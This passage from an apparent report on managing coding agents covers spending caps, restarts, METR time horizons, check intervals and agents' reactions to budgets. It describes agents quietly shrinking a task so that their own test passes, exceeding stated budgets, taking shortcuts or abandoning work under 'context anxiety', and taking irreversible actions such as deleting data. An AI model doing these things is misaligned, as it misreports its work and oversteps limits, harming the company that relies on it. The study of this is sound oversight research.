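The 99th percentile is also hard to measure. In a sample of 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that no run reaches the true 99th percentile, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the one or two largest runs. A company must also leave re-sent text out of its measurements, because the countdown doesn't include it. For the hundred-round run, a countdown based on all the tokens sent would be more than fifty times too large.

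Anthropic's advice to measure without a budget also applies to hard caps. A company that has always capped its runs at $4 can find out how many would have succeeded at $8 by giving the higher cap to a random selection of repairs, perhaps one in twenty. If engineers chose promising cases instead, the higher cap would look better than it is. The test costs about 80 cents extra per selected repair, but it takes time. At 100 repairs a night, collecting 100 runs with the higher cap takes twenty nights, and there is still a 13% chance that none of them succeeds at a cost between $4 and $8.

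### Restarting instead of extending

When a run reaches its cap, the company can also abandon it and start again with an empty history. In the worked example, half of the runs have not succeeded after $1, and 40% of those succeed if they continue for another dollar. If attempts were independent, a fresh one would succeed 50% of the time for the same dollar, so restarting would be better. If the company restarted at $1 until a run succeeded, each repair would cost $2 on average and net $18, compared with $13.90 from the best single cap.

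This is a version of the economist Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with random prizes and must decide when to stop. If the boxes are identical, the rule is to open another as long as the expected improvement on the best prize so far exceeds the cost of opening it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the problem to repeated answers from a language model.

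However, attempts at the same fault are far from independent, because some faults are easy for an agent and others are beyond it. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence in 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, using the intraclass correlation. This is 0 if attempts at the same fault are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if all attempts at a fault end the same way. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across four combinations of model and harness.

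If the average success rate is *p* and the correlation between attempts is ρ, a fresh attempt after one failure succeeds with probability *p*(1 − ρ). With *p* = 50% and ρ = 0.8, that is 10%. The correlation was measured on the final results of whole runs, so it may not hold exactly for success within the first dollar. But a fresh attempt would have to be four times as likely to succeed to match the 40% from continuing.

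Srinivasan and colleagues also tested whether early signs of failure could identify the runs worth restarting. They checked each run at several points, mainly after 20,000 tokens. By then, the agent had run a test in 88% of the runs in their largest set and had edited code in 33%. Among attempts at the same fault, several prediction methods, including a small language model trained for the purpose, did no better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.5). The methods did somewhat better across different faults because they could partly detect which faults were hard.

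The researchers then replayed the runs under shared caps, so that a restarted run had only the tokens left over from the first attempt. With a cap of 75,000 tokens, restarting the runs that looked worst solved up to 2 percentage points more faults than restarting the same number at random. Nearly all of this advantage came from not restarting runs on easy faults. Continuing the original run solved more faults with fewer tokens than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 combinations of cap and threshold.

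Restarts may be somewhat more cost-effective than these results suggest. Srinivasan and colleagues measured a run's length by counting each message once, which ignores the money a restart saves by clearing the history. At the cached prices given earlier, two 50-round runs cost 63% as much as one 100-round run.

Attempts to fix the same fault sometimes diverge early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a repair in which a file search at the sixth step led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its estimated chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero. Such moments are hard to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-6 models to find the decisive mistake in a run, the models also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 7 percentage points, because it discarded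 runs that would have succeeded.

A restart does better if it keeps some of the earlier work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop runs that seemed likely to fail. The replacement run started with an empty history but could inspect the code changes from the first attempt and apply or ignore them. On a benchmark of software faults, this raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarts without the old changes raised it only to 66.8%, though they also had a full new budget.

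The marginal rule can be applied to such gains. Wang and colleagues used a more cautious monitor to raise success rates by 3 to 4 percentage points across three models, with 20.5 to 36.9% more tokens. If an ordinary run costs $2, the extra tokens cost 41 to 74 cents per run, so each additional success costs roughly $10 to $25.

The monitor can also stop runs without restarting them. When it was set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 20.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's tokens. For a $2 run, this saves 41 cents and lowers the success rate by about 3.3 percentage points, so the company saves more than it loses only if a success is worth less than about $12. A rule based only on run length saved 11.4% under the same restriction, so more than half of the saving requires no monitor.

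### When past data mislead

All of these calculations assume that tonight's repairs resemble past ones. That may not hold if unrepaired faults go back on the company's list each morning, because hard cases then accumulate. Suppose this halves every success rate in the worked example, so that 25% of repairs succeed at $1, 10% at $2, 5% at $4 and 1% at $8, while 59% never succeed. Raising the cap from $2 to $4 now costs $26 for each additional success instead of $6. The best cap drops to $2, even though the agent, the prices and the value of a repair have not changed.

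Changing the harness, the software around the model, can affect token use as much as changing the model. In the runs that Ouyang and colleagues collected, Qwen3.8-27B used a median of 526,000 tokens per repair in one harness and 212,000 in the other, but Claude Opus 4.6 used 258,000 in the first and 471,000 in the second. A company that switched harnesses and kept its old cap could therefore find the cap far too low or far too high, depending on the model.

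Forecasters that learn from old runs have the same problem. When Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast on an unfamiliar type of task, its forecasts of the remaining cost had errors 47% larger than those of the agents' own estimates. After they added 20 tasks of the new type to its training data, its errors were 15% smaller than the agents'. They also tested forecasts of the cost of a single call for an unfamiliar model. Those were slightly worse than the past median at first, and only 5% better after 20 tasks.

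Other changes affected the forecasts less. TokenCast's errors on repairs longer than any in its training data were at most 8% larger than its errors on a random selection. Switching off GPT-5.4's extra reasoning reduced its median use from 273,000 tokens to 238,000 but did not worsen the forecasts of the remaining cost.

Rules for stopping early can also overfit to one set of tasks. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) tested a rule that checks the first 64 characters of a model's reasoning and stops the run if they match a certain phrase. On 48 short programming problems, the rule solved as many as the largest fixed budget with 44% fewer tokens. But that budget was a weak baseline, because a smaller one used only 4% more tokens than the rule and solved two fewer problems. Across five other families of tasks, the rule cost 5.3% more than the smaller fixed budget.

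The company should measure again after changing the model, the harness or the kind of work, before relying on its old cap. About twenty repairs may be enough to improve a cost forecast, but they are too few to choose between the $4 and $8 caps. Only 2% of repairs succeed after spending between $4 and $8, so a sample of twenty would usually contain none of them.

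## How long can an agent work before someone should check it?

A $4 cap on each repair limits what the company can lose on one fault, but not how long an agent can build on a mistake. The rounding error that spoiled ten repairs in one night, for example, never brought the agent near its spending limit. To catch such errors sooner, the company has to decide how often an engineer or a program should inspect the work.

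### Why long runs go wrong

A language model doesn't tire. The model stays the same overnight, and each call starts with only the text in the prompt. That text changes during the run, and so do the files the agent edits.

Long runs fail more often partly because they have more steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, observes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes *N* steps with probability *p*ᴺ. Its chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 steps at 99.5%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that small gains in accuracy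 per step can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge that a long task required, so they could test execution separately from planning. They attribute models' failures on longer versions of simple tasks to poor execution. They also found that models make more mistakes when the context already contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models also showed this effect, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. Most agents now reason before they act, so the problem may be smaller than it was in 2025.

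An invented example shows how much self-conditioning could matter. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps while its history contains no mistakes, and in 5% once it contains one. Over 100 steps it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if earlier mistakes didn't raise its error rate. If the harness clears the history every 25 steps, the average falls to 1.4.

Instructions also become a smaller share of the prompt as a run gets longer. A 500-token list of house rules makes up 5% of a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, but only 0.24% of the 208,000 tokens at the end of a hundred-round run. A model may follow an early rule less reliably when a long history of commands and test results comes after it, though it doesn't simply weigh text by its share of the prompt. Compaction can drop the rule altogether. The harness can guard against both problems by repeating the rules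 near the end of the prompt.

An agent that starts making careless mistakes may only need a fresh context. But clearing the history also removes what the agent has learned, and restarting in the middle of a repair rarely helped in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues. The best time to clear the history is therefore between repairs, when little would be lost.

But a fresh context doesn't fix errors already in the files. The rounding error is still in the shared function, and an agent that starts the next repair without the earlier history has even less reason to suspect it, so the company still has to check the work.

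### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

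Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set, and the values shifted somewhat, so a comparison should use figures from only one of the two sets.

The best agents then became too capable for the larger set to measure reliably too. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that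 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update included longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on those that required judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

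The hours in METR's "time horizon" measure how difficult a task is for people. METR says they don't measure how long an agent can act autonomously, so a horizon of a working week doesn't mean that a company can leave an agent alone for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person five hours might take an agent one. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a night of 100 small repairs isn't one long task in METR's sense, even if it keeps the agent busy for eight hours.

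The horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time barely depends on how METR treats the human times, but that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.5, that gives a range of about 2 to 11 hours. Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses the data and finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

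Real work can be much harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate at about 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. The OpenAI figure is also inexact because Naam adjusted it upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests.

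Agents also did badly on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%. According to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, each task had an eight-hour limit, and an attempt by the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $51.41 on average. That is about $430 per success. Safety filters lowered the scores of some models, including Opus 5.5, but they can't explain why every model scored zero in law.

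### A constant failure rate

A principal usually needs more than a 50% chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one horizon into others. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes again measured in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

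*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and *h* is the agent's half-life.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If *h* is the horizon for a 50% success rate, the horizon for a success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). That gives 32% of *h* for a success rate of 80%, about a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

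Ord thought the most likely explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. He noted that people seemed to do better. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

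When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore 25% of the 50% horizon, which was close enough to the predicted 32% given the noise in the data. The prediction fails for Claude Opus 4.5, because it puts the 80% horizon at 93 minutes and METR estimated 27.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons seems too large to result only from the type of curve METR fits to estimate them. If the same type of curve were fitted to an agent with a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon or more, but for Opus 4.5 it is 9%.

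The difference grows at higher success rates. This table extends both models from the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, curve through METR's two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 50 min | 4 h 50 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 95% | 21 min | 2 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The last figure is too uncertain to plan around. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a principal who needs 95% or 99% reliability can't find the corresponding horizon by dividing a published 50% horizon by a fixed number.

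Waiting for models to reach 80% reliability on tasks they now complete half the time also takes longer. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach the current 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the ratio between the two stays the same, that takes about a year, compared with six months under Ord's model.

OpenAI's own figures also conflict with a constant failure rate, under which doubling a task's length would square the success rate. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. With a constant failure rate, the second figure would be 21%. In March, the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones,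 where a constant rate would give 5%. This is only a rough test because employees choose which tasks to give the agents and may hand over a long one only if it looks suitable.

### Are some hours safer, or some tasks easier?

In all these data, success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. One interpretation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord himself came to this view in February 2026, writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

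Zhao shows that this doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 32 hours on the easy half of the company's faults and 1 hour on the hard half. For each half, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, as in Ord's model. When the company pools them, the 50% horizon is 3.7 hours and the 80% horizon is 42 minutes, or 19% as long. The hard faults cause most of the failures on short tasks. On long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easy faults, so the overall success rate falls slowly.

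METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon are direct evidence of such a mixture. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

Repeated runs can also help show whether an agent's failure rate rises as it works on a task. If the rate is constant for each task, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as in a single run at a two-hour task. If the rate rises, the chance of succeeding in both runs is higher, and equals the chance of succeeding once at a task shorter than two hours. Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For all five leading models in the older release, the matching task was less than twice as long, which suggests that risk rises during a task. In the newer release, this held for only three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest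 version of the test. It held for none of the ten models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people.

Zhao's test assumes that a long task is like a short one that lasts longer, which METR's data can't confirm. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. It is strong enough to show that the published curves don't prove agents get safer the longer they work, but not to show that agents get more dangerous.

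If a fault is beyond the agent, dividing the night into shorter stretches won't help. A principal who needs high reliability would do better to find out which kinds of work the agent can do. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored the training of models but in only 25% when they wrote code for running models. A company that found a similar gap between types of repair could let the agent handle the reliable type unattended and give the rest to engineers. It would have to identify the reliable type from past results, since an agent's confidence during a run is not a dependable guide.

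### Choosing when to check

Checks are most useful against errors that spoil later work. If the company checks too rarely, it loses hours of repairs built on a bad change, but checking too often takes up most of the night.

Let *C* be the cost of a check, *M* the average working time between serious errors, and *T* the time between checks, all in minutes. Suppose each check finds every serious error, and the company then has to discard all work since the previous check. Checking takes up a share *C*/*T* of the working time. If *T* is much shorter than *M*, an interval contains a serious error with probability of about *T*/*M*, and in that case the whole interval is lost. The wasted share is therefore about

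*W*(*T*) = *C*/*T* + *T*/*M*.

The derivative, −*C*/*T*² + 1/*M*, is zero at *T* = √(*CM*). At this point the company loses as much to checking as to errors.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and serious errors occur every 8 hours on average. Then *T* = √(2 × 480), or about 31 minutes. The table uses the exact probability of an error because the approximation *T*/*M* overstates it for long intervals.

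| Time between checks | Lost to checking | Lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| 31 minutes | 6% | 6% | 13% |
| 1 hour | 3% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 22% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 63% | 64% |

These figures are invented, and no study has established that coding agents make a serious error every 8 hours. But the total changes little near the minimum, so a company that checks every hour instead of every half hour loses only about two or three percentage points, while one that checks only in the morning loses much more.

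*C* depends on who does the check. A program that runs the tests might take 2 minutes. If an engineer spends the same 2 minutes on the check, and an engineer's time is worth six times as much as the agent's, *C* rises to 12 minutes and the best interval to 76. Using a program keeps *C* at 2 minutes, but it can find only the errors its tests cover. If it detects a serious error only half the time, catching one takes two checks on average, and the best interval falls to √(*CM*/2), or 22 minutes.

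The company can estimate *M* by dividing the hours its agents have worked by the number of serious errors that engineers later found. Five errors in 40 hours give an average of 8 hours per error, but with so few errors the true value could plausibly be from about 3.5 to 25 hours. The best interval, *T*, then lies between 20 and 54 minutes, a proportionally narrower range because the formula takes a square root.

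A time horizon is a poor substitute for this estimate. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes fails on average once every 7 hours, measured by how long the work would take a person. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, it fails on average once every 1 hour and 45 minutes of running time, and the company should check every 14 minutes instead of every 29. A time horizon also reflects failures that don't damage later work, such as when an agent gives up on a fault and leaves the code unchanged.

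Assuming that all work since the last check is lost can be too pessimistic. If the engineers can tell when the error occurred and keep everything before it, they lose half an interval's work on average, and the best interval rises to √(2*CM*), or 44 minutes. If the agent makes each repair in a separate copy of the code, the company can check that repair at any time before merging it, and the time between checks matters only for repairs that build on one another.

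Checking at equal intervals also assumes that errors are equally likely throughout the run. If risk rises as the context fills up, the checks should be closer together later in the run, or the harness should start a new context. If mistakes mostly come from misunderstanding the task, an early check is more useful because it can catch a wrong plan before the agent acts on it. Zhao's mixed results don't show which pattern is more common, so equal intervals are a reasonable default until the company has records of when its own agents make mistakes.

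### Irreversible actions

The formula doesn't work when an agent does something the company can't undo. Discarding the last 31 minutes of work doesn't bring back a deleted database or recall an email with the wrong invoice total.

Suppose such an action happens once every *R* hours of work on average and causes damage worth *D* hours. This adds *D*/*R* to the wasted share. The new term doesn't contain *T*, so the best interval is still 31 minutes, however large the damage. If the agent destroys something worth 1,000 hours of work once every 500 hours, the company loses two hours of work for every hour the agent works. Checking every minute would reveal the damage sooner but wouldn't reduce it.

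A check can prevent this kind of harm only if it comes before the action, so the company needs a permission rule or an approval gate. Frequent checks help when the damage grows until someone notices, for example if an agent sends a wrong invoice every minute, but they can't recover the invoices already sent.

Time horizons offer little guidance here. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgment that very few of its tasks are "punishing". An agent that breaks something during a typical METR task can often fix it and still succeed. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, names a greater ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons horizons have grown. That ability helps an agent repair a separate copy of the code, but it doesn't help after the agent has deleted the only copy of the company's invoices.

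## How does an agent behave when it knows its limit?

Software can enforce a $4 cap on each repair whether or not the agent knows about it. The delegation model described earlier treats every hour as equally useful, so in that model telling the agent about the cap makes no difference. An agent that wants 20 extra hours gets the same number of hours whether it plans to stop at the cap or runs into it. But a coding agent that doesn't know its cap may run out of money after changing the code and before testing it, while an agent that knows could save some of its budget for the tests. An agent that knows its cap could also rush, or keep spending because it has money left.

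### Showing a search agent its budget

Much of the case for telling agents their limits comes from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They gave agents difficult questions to research on the web. Each agent had one tool for searching and another for reading pages, and could call each up to 100 times. Some agents also had a "Budget Tracker", which began with a short guide to using the tools when the budget is plentiful or scarce, then showed the number of calls used and left after every tool result.

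The tracker raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. It seems to have helped mainly by making agents less likely to stop early. On one question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker used only 14 of its 100 searches on average. The researchers explain that agents without the tracker stop when they have an answer that looks good enough or get stuck, unaware of how many calls they have left.

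They also compared smaller budgets for the same model and questions:

| Calls allowed per tool | Tracker | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the tracker with 10 calls matched the accuracy of an ordinary agent with 100 calls at 31% lower cost. But with the budget held at 10 calls, adding the tracker *raised* the cost by 31%, so telling an agent its limit may not reduce a company's bill. Each additional correct answer gained by adding the tracker still cost only about 64 cents, compared with about $2 when the budget rose from 10 to 100 calls without a tracker.

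The researchers also built a fuller system, BATS, which adjusts how it plans and checks answers based on the remaining budget. With up to 100 calls per tool, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these questions to 24.6%. Part of that gain came from using more of the budget, because BATS makes new attempts even after it has verified an answer. When it stopped at the first verified answer, it scored 18.7%.

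These experiments don't isolate the effect of knowing the limit, because agents with the tracker received advice as well as numbers, while the other agents received no extra text.

### Testing disclosure against a placebo

Extra text can affect a model more than one would expect. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, asked a model to repair short faulty programs. As a placebo, they gave some runs an unrelated sentence describing the task as one item in a batch of automated repair evaluations. The main experiment had a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and 544 runs per condition.

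| What the agent was told | Cap enforced | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Its budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| The unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Its budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Agents that knew about the enforced cap repaired 4.4 percentage points more programs than agents that were told nothing, but agents given an unrelated sentence as a placebo repaired 7.2 points more. Compared with the placebo, telling agents about the cap lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. With a tighter cap that allowed about one attempt, it lowered the rate by 4.2 points (a loss of between 0.2 and 8.1). A countdown on every turn did no better than a neutral line of text, and adding an instruction to plan or a warning about the consequences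 didn't help either.

Nobody knows why the unrelated sentence helped. Nabi and colleagues tested only one such sentence, and its mention of an evaluation may have changed the model's behaviour. Still, its effect was larger than any of the tracker's gains, so added text alone might explain those gains too.

The two experiments also set very different limits. A search agent with 100 calls can decide to explore further, while a repair agent with two attempts has almost no room to plan how it uses them. Nabi and colleagues add that an agent can count its remaining calls exactly but can't reliably estimate its token use. They tested small open models on single-function programs, so their result may not hold for a frontier model that makes dozens of tool calls on one repair.

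### Clocks and deadlines

Time limits are harder for an agent to follow than limits on calls. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model processes tokens and has no direct measure of elapsed time. Counting tokens is a poor substitute, because some providers offer the same model at several speeds. A coding agent also has to wait for its tools, and a test suite may return the same three lines of text whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes.

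*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared the two kinds of limit in negotiations between agents. When the limit was a number of turns, the agents almost always reached a deal. When the limit was clock time, they often did much better if they could see how much time remained. So if the company wants the agent to plan around a deadline, the harness should show the time left. Showing only the current time may not be enough, because *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents keep failing on such tasks even when they have timestamps. An agent that knows it is 5:40 and must finish by 6:00 still has to judge whether another test run will fit.

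### Context anxiety

Some models react to limits that nobody has told them about. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the best-known case, which Cognition observed when moving its coding agent, Devin, to the new model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that kept track of its own context window. As it neared the end of the window, it summarised its progress and moved quickly to finish the task. This is useful when space is short, but the model also took shortcuts or left work incomplete when it had plenty of room, which Cognition called "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, even though its estimates were very precise.

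Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't solve the problem, and Cognition had to repeat them at the end. Switching on a context window of one million tokens but using only 200,000 worked better, and the model stopped hurrying. In effect, Cognition gave the model a looser limit than the real one. A harness that does this has to compact the history itself, because nothing prompts the model to wrap up at 200,000 tokens.

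Cognition doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred. It can't have severely impaired the agent, since the rebuilt Devin scored 12% better on the company's own tests. The word "anxiety" describes what the model did, and these observations aren't evidence that it felt anything.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, a paper for the ICML conference, studied the behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers knew that a full answer needed at least 7 moves for 3 disks and 4,095 for 12. They gave each of six models 270 puzzles and used language models to search the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out.

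A failure counted as driven by anxiety if the model gave up and cited a lack of space. These made up 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66% by DeepSeek R1, 11% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model Cognition had written about), and 5% by Gemini 2.5 Flash. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, runs with statements about a lack of space were 15 percentage points less accurate, and their correct answers were 54% longer. In a second task, finding paths through a grid, runs with these statements were also less accurate, but their correct answers were shorter, so the extra length may be specific to the disk puzzle.

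Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour partly to models misjudging how many tokens a task needs. Models overestimated the length of their answers by 24% in runs with such statements and underestimated it by 19% in the other runs. However, the researchers collected these estimates after each run, by showing the model its own answer and asking how many tokens it contained. This tests how well a model counts the tokens in finished text, not how many it expected to need when it gave up. The results are consistent with the explanation but don't show that the misjudgement came first.

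Some of the complaints about space were correct. By the researchers' own figures, Claude models need about 25 tokens to write one move, so a 12-disk answer takes about 102,000 tokens, more than the experiment's maximum of 64,000. DeepSeek R1 needs about 53,000 of its 60,000 tokens for the same answer, which leaves little for reasoning. But a 10-disk answer from Claude takes only about 26,000 tokens, so a model that gave up there for lack of space was wrong. Compared with the consensus of three people on 50 runs, the method for detecting complaints missed 20% of the runs with complaints and wrongly flagged 21% of those without.

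Training can reduce complaints about space. The researchers trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such complaints. On 7-disk puzzles, a size left out of the training, the complaint rate fell from 63% to 34%. But the model solved only two of 30 such puzzles, compared with one before, so most of the runs without complaints still failed.

In longer agent tasks, underestimating the remaining cost is probably a more common error than context anxiety. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four environments and found that every model underestimated its remaining cost more often than it overestimated it in every environment. A company should check its own records for both problems, because if an agent already runs for too long, reassuring it would make it more expensive.

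### When the limit looks too small

An agent can also give up because its budget really is too small. Anthropic warns that a model may then refuse the task, stop early or cut the task down drastically. Its example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the service accepts, for a coding task that takes several hours. If a model starts refusing or stopping early after a company sets a budget, Anthropic recommends raising the budget before changing anything else.

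A refusal is often the right response to such a budget, because it uses few resources and the company can see it in the morning. It's worse for the agent to shrink the task without saying so. For the invoice fault, it might correct the total only for the pair of discounts in the report and leave other pairs wrong. The repair would look complete because the test the agent wrote would pass.

The harness can also make a sufficient budget look small by subtracting the whole history from it in every round, instead of only the new text. In the hundred-round run from the start of this report, such a harness would show a one-million-token budget as used up in round 28, when the history contained only 64,000 tokens. Anthropic warns that the model then wraps up earlier than it needs to.

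### Do agents keep to limits they know about?

In some runs of the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the agent was told it had a budget of 1,532 tokens, but nothing enforced the limit. These runs used 9,281 tokens on average, about six times the budget. Much of the excess came from 121 of the 544 runs, which continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

Stating a budget for tool calls didn't ensure that models kept to it either. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models made fewer calls when the price of a call rose, but they still systematically exceeded their budgets. Gemma and one of the Qwen models often did so even when a single call cost more than $50.

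Developers can train models to handle known limits better. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) studied two small Qwen3.5 models in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent completes requests by writing code. The agents saw their total and remaining budgets at every turn. Before training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

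The researchers then compared ten ways of including the budget in the training reward. One of the simplest gave 1 to a run that succeeded within budget and 0 to any other run. A stricter version gave −1 to every run that exceeded its budget. Suppose an agent near its limit has a 30% chance of succeeding within budget and a 40% chance of exceeding it if it continues. Under the first rule, the average reward is 0.3 for continuing and 0 for stopping, so the agent should continue. Under the stricter rule, the average reward for continuing is 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1, so it should stop.

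The results fit this calculation. Agents trained with the stricter reward generally complied best, but their rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the simpler reward. The researchers suggest that the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit. So even when training makes a model obey limits, the principal may lose some work that would have fitted within them.

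Trained agents also learned to use a small budget efficiently. With a limit of 10 steps, they made about 1.9 requests to the apps per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. Much of this improvement carried over to budgets and tasks they hadn't been trained on, but no method made agents comply every time. The agents also tended to use more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger. If the company's agent behaves the same way, announcing a generous budget will make some repairs cost more than necessary.

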